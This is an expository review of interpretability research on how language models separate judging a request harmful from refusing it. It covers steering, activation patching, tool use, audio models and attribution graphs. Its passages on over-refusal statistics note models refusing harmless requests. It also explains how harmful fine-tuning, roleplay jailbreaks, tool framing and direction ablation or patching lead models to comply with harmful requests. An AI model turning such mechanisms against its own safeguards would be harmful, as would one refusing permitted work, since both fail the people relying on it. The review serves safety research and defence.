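Harmful fine-tuning means training a model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. This makes the model stop refusing, so it can show which internal signals have to change for refusal to stop. Zhao and colleagues report that the harm signal hardly changed. The fine-tuned model answered harmful requests, but its internal representations of them were still near the harmful cluster.

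The paper's project page also reports little change in the refusal signal. This is harder to reconcile with the paper's account of the last template token. If the states there stayed close to those of refused requests while the model complied, they no longer tracked its behaviour. Fine-tuning may have changed how later computation uses the signal, or the score may always have measured something that only accompanied refusal in the original model.

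### What a low cosine can establish

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the corresponding directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak similarity in conversations where an attacker works towards a harmful answer over several turns.

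These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the directions come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that the hidden states in four models effectively use between 8 and 15 dimensions at the template token where the models commit to a reply, compared with more than 33 at content tokens. Directions fitted in such different conditions will tend to differ even if the model does not distinguish harm from refusal.

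The harmfulness and refusal directions can be very similar when measured at the same position. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) took both from the hidden state just before the answer. Where they could estimate both, the cosine between them was 76 to 97 per cent of the highest value their data allowed. Their refusal direction compared refused with answered requests among harmful ones only, so the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests doesn't explain the overlap. The directions may overlap because models are more likely to refuse requests that are more harmful. The overlap also fits Zhao and colleagues' view that states at the end of the template mostly reflect what the model is about to do.

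*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that two directions can affect each other even when they are perpendicular. For example, adding a harm signal at "email" in layer 10 can raise the refusal reading at the template in layer 15, because attention carries information between the two positions. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests.

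A single harmfulness direction is also an average over different harms. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between risk categories more than refusal directions did, and *harmfulness directions in olmo* found no single direction shared by all subcategories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals, including refusals for lack of ability or lack of detail in the request, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

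### The reply inversion task

Since adding either direction can cause a refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a request harmful and tending to refuse it would produce different outputs. In their reply inversion task, they state what a user wants, ask the model whether this could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their slides give two examples.

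| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | adding it gives "Certainly" | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | subtracting it gives "No" | "No" |

The strongest result is the switch to "Certainly" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction in an ordinary conversation produces words such as "Sorry", but in this task it produces a word that models normally use when they agree to help. A direction that only promoted refusal words would have pushed the model towards "No" in both settings, so the harmfulness direction must do something else.

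The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because the answer for the cake was "No" before the steering and stays "No" after it. The answer would also be "No" if the steering had no effect, or if it strongly promoted the word "No" without changing any judgement. The unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the judgement stayed the same.

In the bomb example, steering along the refusal direction changes the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". A harm signal would have strengthened "Certainly", so this is good evidence that the refusal direction isn't simply a harm signal. But it doesn't show that the model still judged the bomb harmful, because the experiment's only evidence about that judgement is the one-word answer, which reversed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to a push towards refusal words. That is plausible given what the direction does elsewhere,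 but an intervention that made the bomb seem harmless to the model would produce the same answer.

To help separate these explanations, the prompt could instead ask whether the request is safe, with "Certainly" for safe and "No" for unsafe. Adding a direction that promotes "No" should then make the model answer "No" to the cake request, while adding one that lowers its assessment of harm should leave the answer as "Certainly". Using neutral answers such as "A" and "B", and swapping their meanings halfway through the experiment, would reduce the problem further. It wouldn't remove every effect of the format, since *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) links a required answer format to weaker refusal.

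### Questions from readers

In a forum post about the work, Zhao and colleagues described the task the wrong way round, as one reader noticed. They wrote that harmful instructions would elicit refusal tokens and harmless ones affirmative tokens, but under their prompt the model should answer "Certainly" when the request is harmful. The cake and bomb examples have the correct order, so this was a slip in the text and does not affect the result.

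Another reader asked whether the "refusal rate" in the figure for this task was just the share of "No" answers. If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had failed to cause refusal, because a model that says "No" has still answered the question. On this view, the experiment undermines the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

The authors confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. They wanted a setting where the two directions would produce opposite results. They also suggested that fine-tuning teaches models to refuse with certain tokens, and that the refusal direction mostly promotes those tokens. Like Arditi and colleagues, they said the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They agreed that it would be worth investigating whether models represent declining to answer as a separate concept.

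The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between the two words. The authors expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer, and sometimes reply with something like "No", but they gave no rates. If many of the outputs were real refusals, the forced choice would explain why none appeared in the original task, and the reader's objection would be much weaker.

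### Attempts to repeat the result

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering with other models. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33 per cent of the judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions added at the same strength. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and shifted them slightly towards "safe". The replication therefore rests on Qwen, where two-thirds of the replies stayed the same.

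The same paper also measured how accurately models judged moral scenarios with the refusal direction suppressed, a test that doesn't use "No" and "Certainly". In OLMo-3-7B, accuracy hardly differed, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Judging and refusing seem easier to separate in OLMo than in Llama, but this evidence is indirect because judging whether someone in a story acted wrongly differs from judging whether a request is harmful.

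These experiments support a distinction between harm and refusal in at least some models. They are weaker evidence that a model believes, in the everyday sense, that a request is harmful. The harmfulness direction can change a model's answer when the prompt asks about harm, but the question itself may trigger an assessment the model wouldn't otherwise make. The direction could also represent something close to harm, such as a dangerous topic, that the model uses to answer the question. Its causal effect isn't selective either, since *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that adding it under attack raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

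### Harm stays readable when tools are available

Tool use provides a test without steering, because changing the setting alters how often models refuse the same underlying requests. Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. In the conversational condition, the model had no tools and answered in text. In another, it could see relevant tools but was told to answer in prose. In the last, it was told to carry out the task with a tool call.

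The table gives the refusal rates, and the AUROC of a harm direction fitted and tested within each setting.

| Model | Refused, conversation (%) | Refused, tools visible (%) | Refused, told to act (%) | AUROC, conversation | AUROC, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 | 0.947 | 0.892 |
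| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 0.937 | 0.887 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 | 0.930 | 0.820 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 0.911 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 | 0.917 | 0.892 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 | 0.811 | 0.735 |

Refusals fell in every model when tools were visible. An agent-style system prompt without tools had only small and inconsistent effects, so having tools available seems to matter more than the framing. The harm signal weakened somewhat but remained easy to detect. Directions fitted on conversational prompts also separated harmful from harmless tool prompts, with an AUROC between 0.758 and 0.913. In the clearest case, Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer than one in ten harmful tasks when told to act, although its hidden states still separated harmful from harmless tasks well.

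A high AUROC does not by itself show that the model's harm readings are as high as before. For example, a model might refuse when its harm reading exceeds 3, with harmful requests at 5 and harmless ones at 1. If tools lower every reading by 3, the values become 2 and −2. The model stops refusing, but AUROC stays perfect because harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 instead would have the same effect on refusals.

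Rodríguez and colleagues addressed this by comparing refusal rates at equal harm readings. In conversation, the models refused at most readings, while with tools they rarely refused at lower readings and refused much more often above a certain level. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in conversation than with tools. The reading at which a model refused half the time was higher with tools in all eight models. In five of them, this threshold in conversation was below the reading of every harmful request in the data, so its exact value is unknown.

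They conclude that tools change how a model converts harm into refusal, and that a loss of perceived harm doesn't explain the gap. They found that tools shifted the hidden states no more along the harm direction than along random ones. But this comparison assumes that the same reading means the same amount of harm in both settings. Harm directions fitted separately in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, the neurons that contributed most to the harm reading in one setting mattered less in the other. The models evidently build the signal somewhat differently when tools are present, so readings from the two settings are hard to compare.

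The researchers used a judge model to classify answers in conversation, but with tools they checked whether the output contained a relevant tool call. Some of the difference in refusal rates could come from this difference in scoring or from the wording of the prompts. These are unlikely to explain a drop from 94 to 10 per cent, but they could matter for the smaller gaps.

### Predicting one's own refusals

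Researchers can't read the hidden states of most commercial models, but they can prompt the models for judgements. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, state their confidence and rate the harm from 1 to 5, and then sent each model the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests and two paraphrases of each gave 900 comparisons per model.

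Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly in 95.7 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 93.0, GPT-5.2 in 88.9 and Llama 3.1 405B in 80.0. Llama's lower score came mainly from predicting too many refusals. With that bias accounted for, Llama was about as good as the Claude models at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it would answer.

Sonnet 4 also overpredicted refusal. It predicted a refusal and then answered 60 times, but predicted an answer and then refused only 3 times. GPT-5.2 showed no such tendency, with 45 unexpected answers and 55 unexpected refusals. Sonnet 4's error rate was 20.7 per cent for requests that Gondil had classified as likely harmful and 9.0 per cent for borderline ones. The error counts were closer, at about 31 and 27, because the data contained twice as many borderline requests.

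Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3 per cent for borderline requests and 57 per cent for likely harmful ones, so refusal was least predictable for the likely harmful requests. The stated harm rating predicted errors better than any other feature, with a correlation of 0.27. Gondil attributes this to models recognising these requests as harmful but having a higher threshold for refusing than they predict. If so, the models' stated judgments would parallel an internal harm signal that doesn't lead to refusal.

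However, a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation, and some of the errors have simpler explanations. A question about refusing may make a model more cautious than the request alone would. Responses also varied between paraphrases, especially in GPT-5.2, which behaved consistently on 75 per cent of requests. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline part of a request and help with the rest. A harm rating from 1 to 5 also differs from a reading of a hidden state, and no experiment here compared the two in one model.

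### Forms of the gap between recognition and refusal

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. This happened with the harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues' models answered, if the cluster at the last instruction token really reflects harm. It also happened with some jailbreaks, for which the harm score stayed high while the refusal score turned negative. The tool-use results are probably another example. More training in recognising harm would do little in these cases, because recognition isn't leading to refusal. *HARC* (2026) addresses this with a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, while Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, uses the harm signal directly instead of relying on the model to refuse.

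A model sometimes does the reverse, representing a request as harmless but refusing it anyway. In the clustering experiment, wrongly refused requests lay near the harmless cluster at the last instruction token and near the refused cluster at the end of the template. This over-refusal has a different cause from misjudging a request, such as mistaking a phishing quiz for a phishing attempt. Training the model to tell quizzes from attacks would correct the misjudgement but wouldn't help if the model already tells them apart and still refuses.

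In other cases, the model never recognizes the request as harmful. This may happen when a request uses an unusual encoding and the model fails to work out its meaning before the answer begins. Some attacks also appear to weaken recognition, since *HARC* reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction before generation. The type of failure may differ between models even for the same prompt. Chang and colleagues found that models trained on the same data with different pretraining seeds were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Refusal failures in these models correlated at 0.811 across prompts, compared with 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run.

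*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, notes that refusal rates can't distinguish a model that fails to recognise harm from one that recognises it but doesn't refuse. The distinction matters because the paper proposes more or better safety data for the first problem and better use of the existing signal for the second. It tried to tell the two apart with a probe transferred to the encoded prompts, but withdrew the attempt. A low score from such a probe could mean that the model missed the harm, or that it represents the harm along a direction the probe wasn't fitted to detect.

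## Patching experiments that compare the instruction with the template

Harm is readable at the instruction tokens and refusal at the template tokens, but a readable signal may have no effect on the answer. Patching can test which positions affect the answer. The studies that compared positions this way seem to contradict each other. One found that the template matters far more than the instruction, and another found the largest effect just after the harmful word.

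### Attention shifts towards the template

Leong and colleagues suspected that chat models rely too heavily on the template when they decide whether to refuse. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request from JailbreakBench with a harmless one from Alpaca that had the same number of tokens, so that token positions lined up.

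Before patching anything, they measured attention from the last template token, whose final state produces the first answer token. For each attention head, they added up the weights on the tokens in region $R$ (instruction or template), averaged the sum over requests, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

A head that gives the template 30 per cent of its attention on harmless requests and 50 per cent on harmful ones has a $\delta$ of +0.2 for the template. Across heads, the distribution of $\delta$ had a longer positive tail for the template and a longer negative tail for the instruction. One head of Llama-3-8B attended to "tea" in a harmless request but to the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

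The average shift in that model was small, with the instruction losing 5 percentage points of attention and the template gaining 4.5. In Llama-2-7B, the instruction lost 17.8 points, but the template gained only 2.5. Another 15 went to the first token of the sequence, which comes before the request and so can't contain anything about it. Leong and colleagues suggest that these heads were in effect idle, since heads often attend to the first token when they retrieve nothing useful.

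Attention weights are weak evidence of influence, because a head may attend heavily to a token and copy almost nothing from it. The template's total also includes the last template token's attention to itself, which retrieves nothing from other positions.

### Replacing what the heads copy

Leong and colleagues therefore turned to patching. They define the indirect effect of an internal quantity $r$ as

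$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $m$ is a measure of the outcome, and "do" means that the experimenter sets $r$ to its value from the other run and lets the computation continue. Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ was the harmful request and the patch came from its harmless partner. The quantities they replaced were value vectors, which are what an attention head copies from a position, at either the instruction tokens or the template tokens. They started with the heads that had the largest effect when they patched both regions together, and then added more.

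The experiments used a probe score, which can be computed without generating full answers. The score is the projection of the last template token's final-layer state onto the difference between the average harmless and average harmful states. The experiments did not patch the value vectors at that token, because doing so would have affected the score directly.

Suppose a harmful request scores −4 and its harmless partner +6. If patching in the template values from the harmless run raises the harmful request's score to +3, the indirect effect is 7, or 0.7 of the gap between the two runs. If patching in the instruction values raises it only to −3, the effect is 1, or 0.1 of the gap. In the actual experiments, patching the template in a small number of important heads closed much of the gap, while patching the instruction in the same heads did little. In most of the models, patching the instruction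 still closed much less of the gap as more heads were patched.

The probe classified 98.7 per cent of cases correctly in cross-validation, but its labels came from the requests, not the model's behaviour. Its score therefore measures how much the final state resembles that of a harmless request. That state also determines the probabilities of the first answer token, so the score probably correlates with the model's opening words, but the patching experiment didn't test this.

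The design of the comparison may also favour the template. Leong and colleagues say that each patch left the other region's states unchanged. If the template kept its states from the harmful run while they replaced the instruction's values, the patch could affect only the direct route from the instruction to the last template token. The other template tokens would still hold information from the harmful request. A low score for the instruction would then show that its information mostly reaches the last template token through the rest of the template, rather than that the instruction tokens contribute little.

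### From the probe score to whole answers

A further experiment by Leong and colleagues used complete answers. They kept harmless values at the template tokens while the model responded to harmful requests from HarmBench, and a separate classifier judged whether it complied. Compliance rose about as much as under established jailbreaks, and in some models more, so the template affects the model's answers as well as a probe score. The two Llama 3 models, which resisted the ordinary attacks best, were also vulnerable to this one.

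One of the answers began by announcing a maths problem unrelated to the user's request, then returned to the topic the user had asked about. Leong and colleagues think the maths came from the harmless request that supplied the patch. If so, the template tokens hold a summary of what the user wants as well as a decision on whether to help. Patching them replaces both, so the model might stop refusing only because the summary now describes a harmless request. The model could still return to the original topic because later answer tokens can attend to the instruction.

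They also used probes at each layer and template position of Llama-3-8B to study how jailbreaks affect the template. When a prompt contained an attack, the probes classified few states near the end of the template as harmful in the early layers. In the middle layers, this share rose steeply if the attack failed, to about the level for an undisguised harmful request, but only modestly if it succeeded. These results are consistent with evidence of harm building up in the template as depth increases, although probes can't show whether the missing evidence caused the model to comply.

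### A peak just after the harmful word

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, patched in the opposite direction. They inserted hidden states from a run on a harmful request, such as "How to make a bomb?", into a run on a harmless one, such as "How to make a cake?", and checked whether the model refused the harmless request. Most of their patches covered three consecutive layers because patching a single layer had a weaker effect.

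Patching at the words before "bomb" had no effect, as the causal mask guarantees. Patching at "bomb" caused refusals from the earliest layers, as expected, since the patch puts the harmful word into the harmless request. More interestingly, patching at the next token, the question mark, had a negligible effect in the early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on average over 40 pairs of requests, aligned on the harmful word.

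In those averages, the most effective layers to patch were deeper for tokens further from the harmful word, as we would expect if attention passes information along the sequence. The question mark starts as the same vector in both runs, so patching it before attention has brought in anything about "bomb" changes nothing. Patching it very late is also ineffective, because attention has already copied the relevant information from it to later tokens.

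A second experiment compared patching at the token after the harmful word with patching at the final token of the input, using 160 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. In Llama, patches one token wide and three layers deep produced a peak refusal rate above 0.6 at the token after the harmful word and about 0.3 at the final token. The rate was also higher at the earlier position with patches three tokens wide, but slightly higher at the final position with patches six tokens wide.

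The patch doesn't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model constructs its refusal mid-sentence, right after the harmful concept. The state at the question mark may contain a refusal, a judgement of harm, or only the information that the request is about making a bomb, from which the model could compute the judgement and refusal at later tokens. Any of these would make the model refuse the cake request. One way to check would be to patch from a harmless request on the same subject, such as "How to spot a bomb?". If that also caused refusals, the subject alone would be enough to trigger them.

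### Windows, scores and directions

The width of the patch can explain the reversal within the second experiment. In the Llama 3 format, "How to make a bomb?" occupies positions 6 to 11, with "bomb" at 10 and the question mark at 11. The template occupies positions 12 to 16.

| Patch ending at the final token | Positions replaced | Includes the question mark? |
|---|---|---|
| one token wide | 16 | no |
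| three tokens wide | 14 to 16 | no |
| six tokens wide | 11 to 16 | yes |

Hu and colleagues attribute the final token's gain to this overlap. But the widest patch also replaces the whole template, unlike the two narrower ones. If the template tokens hold the signal jointly, patching one of them would have a weak effect and patching all five a strong one, whether or not the patch included the question mark. A patch five tokens wide would distinguish the two explanations in this example. Longer requests, with several neutral words between the harmful concept and the template, would also distinguish them.

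The scoring could also contribute. Hu and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model wrote one, and some patches produced "I'm" followed by "happy" instead of "sorry". A patch at the final token most directly influences the first answer token, but the model then continues to attend to the unpatched request about a cake. A patch at the question mark changes the template states that follow it and remains available to every answer token. Scoring full answers therefore favours the question mark, and scoring only the first token would improve the final token's result.

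The experiments by the two teams differ in almost every other respect as well.

| | Leong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Request that receives the patch | harmful | harmless |
| What the patch replaces | value vectors in chosen heads | whole hidden states in one or three layers |
| Positions compared | the whole instruction against the template without its last token | one, three or six tokens at each of two places |
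| Measure | probe score at the last template token | refusal in the generated text |
| Larger effect | template | token after the harmful word, except with six-token patches |

Leong and colleagues tested whether harmful states were necessary for refusal. Hu and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, so they tested only whether those states were sufficient, as they acknowledge. A single mechanism can give both results. Suppose the question mark holds a harm signal in layer 12 and the template tokens copy it in layer 14. Inserting the signal at the question mark of a harmless request makes the model refuse, because the template tokens copy it. Removing the signal from the question mark of a harmful request changes very little if the template tokens keep their own copy.

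The regions also overlap. The token after the harmful word is often the last token of the instruction, but it is the first token of the template if the request ends with the harmful word and has no punctuation. In Gemma-2-2B, Leong and colleagues put a quotation mark after the request about a bomb and found that this token had large effects in the middle layers, much like those in the template. They regard the quotation mark as an extension of the template, whereas Hu and colleagues regard the question mark as the place where refusal begins. Both may be describing the same phenomenon. Models tend to store information about preceding text at punctuation, and they may do so at the mark that ends a request. However, the quotation mark result comes from a single pair of requests.

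### What roleplay changes

Roleplay jailbreaks surround a harmful request with a persona, a fictional scenario and further instructions, but leave the request itself visible. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measured what happens to the harm signal between the request and the template in these jailbreaks. The study used four open-weight models, 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. Four roleplay texts reduced average refusal rates from 41–99 per cent to 0–10 per cent, depending on the model and collection.

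They wrote a benign counterpart for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output but without the harmful aim. Both versions went to the model plainly and inside the roleplay. Subtracting the average benign state from the average harmful state gives a contrast, which they call $r$ for plain requests and $\delta$ for requests in roleplay. Their score measures how much of the plain contrast survives:

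$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. If the plain contrast at the request is (4, 2) and roleplay turns it into (3, 2), the score is (12 + 4)/20, or 0.8. If the plain contrast at the template is (2, 4) and roleplay turns it into (1, 0), the score is 2/20, or 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the template "refusal transfer".

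They computed both scores separately for requests that the model stopped refusing under roleplay and requests it still refused. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers for the three models with both kinds of request.

| Requests | Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
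| AdvBench | Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.349 |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.358 |

Roleplay leaves the contrast at the request mostly intact, and the strength of that contrast is a poor guide to whether the model still refuses. In Gemma, it was a little higher when refusal was lost. The contrast at the template drops sharply under roleplay, and drops further when the model complies. Most of this drop is a loss of length. In Llama on AdvBench, the contrast at the template shrank to 29 per cent of its original length and had a cosine of 0.47 with its original direction. The contrast at the request kept 99 per cent of its length and had a cosine of 0.81.

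Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. Roleplay instructions placed after the request can change the states at the template but not the states at the request. Chowdhury and colleagues point this out, and do not claim to have isolated a failure to transfer information. The states at the template also have to represent a much longer prompt, and the difference between the harmful request and its counterpart is only a small part of it. A contrast between two harmless requests might shrink just as much, and measuring that would be a useful control.

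Dilution of this kind is less likely to explain the difference between lost and kept refusals, since the prompts in both groups contain the same roleplay text. For one of the four texts in Llama, transfer was 0.146 when refusal was lost and 0.379 when it was kept. Some groups of kept refusals were tiny, with two requests for one text in Llama on HarmBench. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison using one shared reference contrast and only the texts with at least 20 kept refusals. The gaps were then between 0.22 and 0.45, and all the confidence intervals excluded zero. In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts had a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. Gemma's prompts had no system message in either condition, and Gemma showed the same pattern.

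### Restoring the contrast

To test whether the weakened contrast matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, $r - \delta$, to the template states of harmful requests in roleplay. At the best layer and strength, Llama again refused every such request, for all four roleplay texts and both collections. The best refusal rates ranged from 76 to 100 per cent in Gemma and from 71 to 100 per cent in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3-14B, adding the missing part raised the refusal rate by 99 percentage points for one text and by 0.2 for another. Removing the plain contrast from requests without roleplay weakened refusal.

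These are the best results from a search over many settings, and the repair was tested on the same requests used to compute it. The repair is also close to adding a refusal direction, which makes models refuse harmless requests too. Related edits, which shifted the template states towards their average without the fictional scenario, raised refusals of benign requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The repair shows that template states can restore refusal under roleplay, but not that the weakened contrast caused the loss of refusal.

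A more targeted experiment swapped the outputs of three attention heads in Llama between two versions of the same prompt, one with the scenario and one without. Putting the scenario-free outputs into the prompt with the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56 percentage points, while the reverse swap raised it by only 20 points. Swapping the outputs of random groups of heads did not reproduce the reduction. The three heads evidently matter a lot when the scenario is present, but their outputs alone reproduce only part of its effect.

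### First-token scores and actual answers

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) compared components of the model instead of token positions. The models join a speech encoder to a text model that already has safety training, and Foo and Lee wanted to know which part refusal of a spoken request depends on. They used 588 pairs of harmful and benign requests in synthetic speech. At each site, they removed the direction that separated harmful from benign requests and measured the effect on the first answer token.

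The refusal margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of typical refusal openings, such as "I'm", to that of typical compliant ones, such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin was 6.85, a ratio of about 940 to 1. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the margin by 7.10. Removing the equivalent direction at the projector, which connects the speech encoder to the text model, lowered it by only 0.013. The margin still depended on the audio, since blanking out the encoder's output lowered it by 4.7.

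The size of the effect in layer 16 depended partly on wording, because the harmful requests were natural commands and the benign ones came from templates. With natural benign requests, the effect fell to 1.79, still far larger than the 0.03 in layer 8. Harmful and benign requests were almost perfectly separable in layer 8, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Later layers may rebuild a signal removed in an early layer. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but that range includes layer 15, where the effect is large on its own.

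The effect on actual answers varied much more between models than the effect on the margin did. The fourth column below adds the change in margin to the original margin. The sum is only a rough guide, because Foo and Lee measured the two in separate runs.

| Model | Original margin | Change | Sum | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
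| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |

In DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox, refusal openings probably remained more likely than compliant ones even after the intervention, so we would expect most of their answers to stay the same. This explains much of the variation, but the margin doesn't predict the rest. Voxtral's margin moved further past zero than Qwen's, yet fewer of Voxtral's answers changed. Foo and Lee warn that controlling the first token may not control what the model goes on to write, and that their method locates what the margin depends on, "not where refusal is computed".

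The same warning applies to the probe score used by Leong and colleagues, which also depends on a single state before the answer begins. Their experiment with full answers partly addresses this concern, because the model's behaviour changed too.

### Relay and origin

Replacing the template states changes the answer whether the model computes the judgement that a request is harmful at the template tokens or only relays it through them. In the first case, the template tokens receive only the content of the request. In the second, the model has already computed the judgement at the instruction tokens. The change in the answer therefore doesn't show where the model computed the judgement.

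The table gives the expected effect of four interventions on a harmful request, assuming that the last template token gets all the information it uses through the earlier template tokens.

| Intervention | Template is a relay | Template is the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the template states | refusal stops | refusal stops |
| Replace the instruction states and let the template respond | refusal stops | refusal stops |
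| Replace the instruction states and hold the template fixed | refusal continues | refusal continues |
| Change only the harm judgement at the instruction and let the template respond | refusal stops | refusal continues |

The region patches by Leong and colleagues correspond to the first and third rows, assuming they held the other region fixed. Hu and colleagues ran the second in reverse, inserting part of a harmful request into a harmless run. None of these experiments can distinguish a region that relays a judgement from the one where it originates, because replacing a whole state at the instruction changes the content of the request along with any judgement about it. The work on roleplay has the same limitation, because a weak contrast at the template could mean either that a judgement didn't reach the template or that the judgement was formed at the template tokens and came out differently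 in the request's fictional setting.

The judgement may also keep forming after the template. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that often answers harmful requests in the Indian languages. They added a harm direction in a middle layer at the last position of the prompt. This raised the log-probability of a refusal token by 1.7 when measured at that layer, but the gain had disappeared by the output. When they added the direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4 per cent of benign ones. The failure of the single addition is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that reasons first is unlikely to open with a refusal anyway, and the log-probability of a refusal token at the output was about −38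 even without the intervention. But the success of the repeated addition suggests that in this model the harm signal has to act throughout the answer, so neither the instruction nor the template would be the sole origin of the refusal.

The fourth row requires an intervention that changes only the harm judgement. The nearest available method is steering along a harmfulness direction, which Zhao and colleagues found makes models refuse harmless requests. If that direction represents a judgement, the result favours the view that the template tokens relay a judgement made at the instruction. If it represents a dangerous topic, the model could still be judging harm at the template tokens.

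## Tracing the layers, attention heads and features involved

Patching whole hidden states can't separate a judgement of harm from the topic of a request, so researchers look at the layers and components that build those states. They have found chains of components that lead from a judgement of harm to refusal, but no single component that determines whether the model refuses.

### Features and attribution graphs

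A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to express a model's activity as a combination of *features*. Each feature ideally represents something recognisable, such as blackmail or an apology. It has a strength at every token, which is nearly always zero. When the feature is active, it adds its own direction to the hidden state. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. One kind of network trained for this purpose is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a hidden state from a small number of active features.

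Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The tool replaces the neurons in the model's MLPs with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are active features and whose links show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. Each graph leads to one output token, and for refusals they chose "I" because Haiku nearly always begins a refusal with it.

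Suppose a refusal feature has a strength of 5. The graph might trace 3 of this to a feature for harmful requests, 1 to a feature for conversations with an assistant, and 1 to an "error node", which stands for whatever the features don't reproduce, leaving a fifth of the refusal feature's input unexplained. The graph also describes a "replacement model" that only approximates the original, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing features in Haiku itself.

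### From a particular danger to a harmful request

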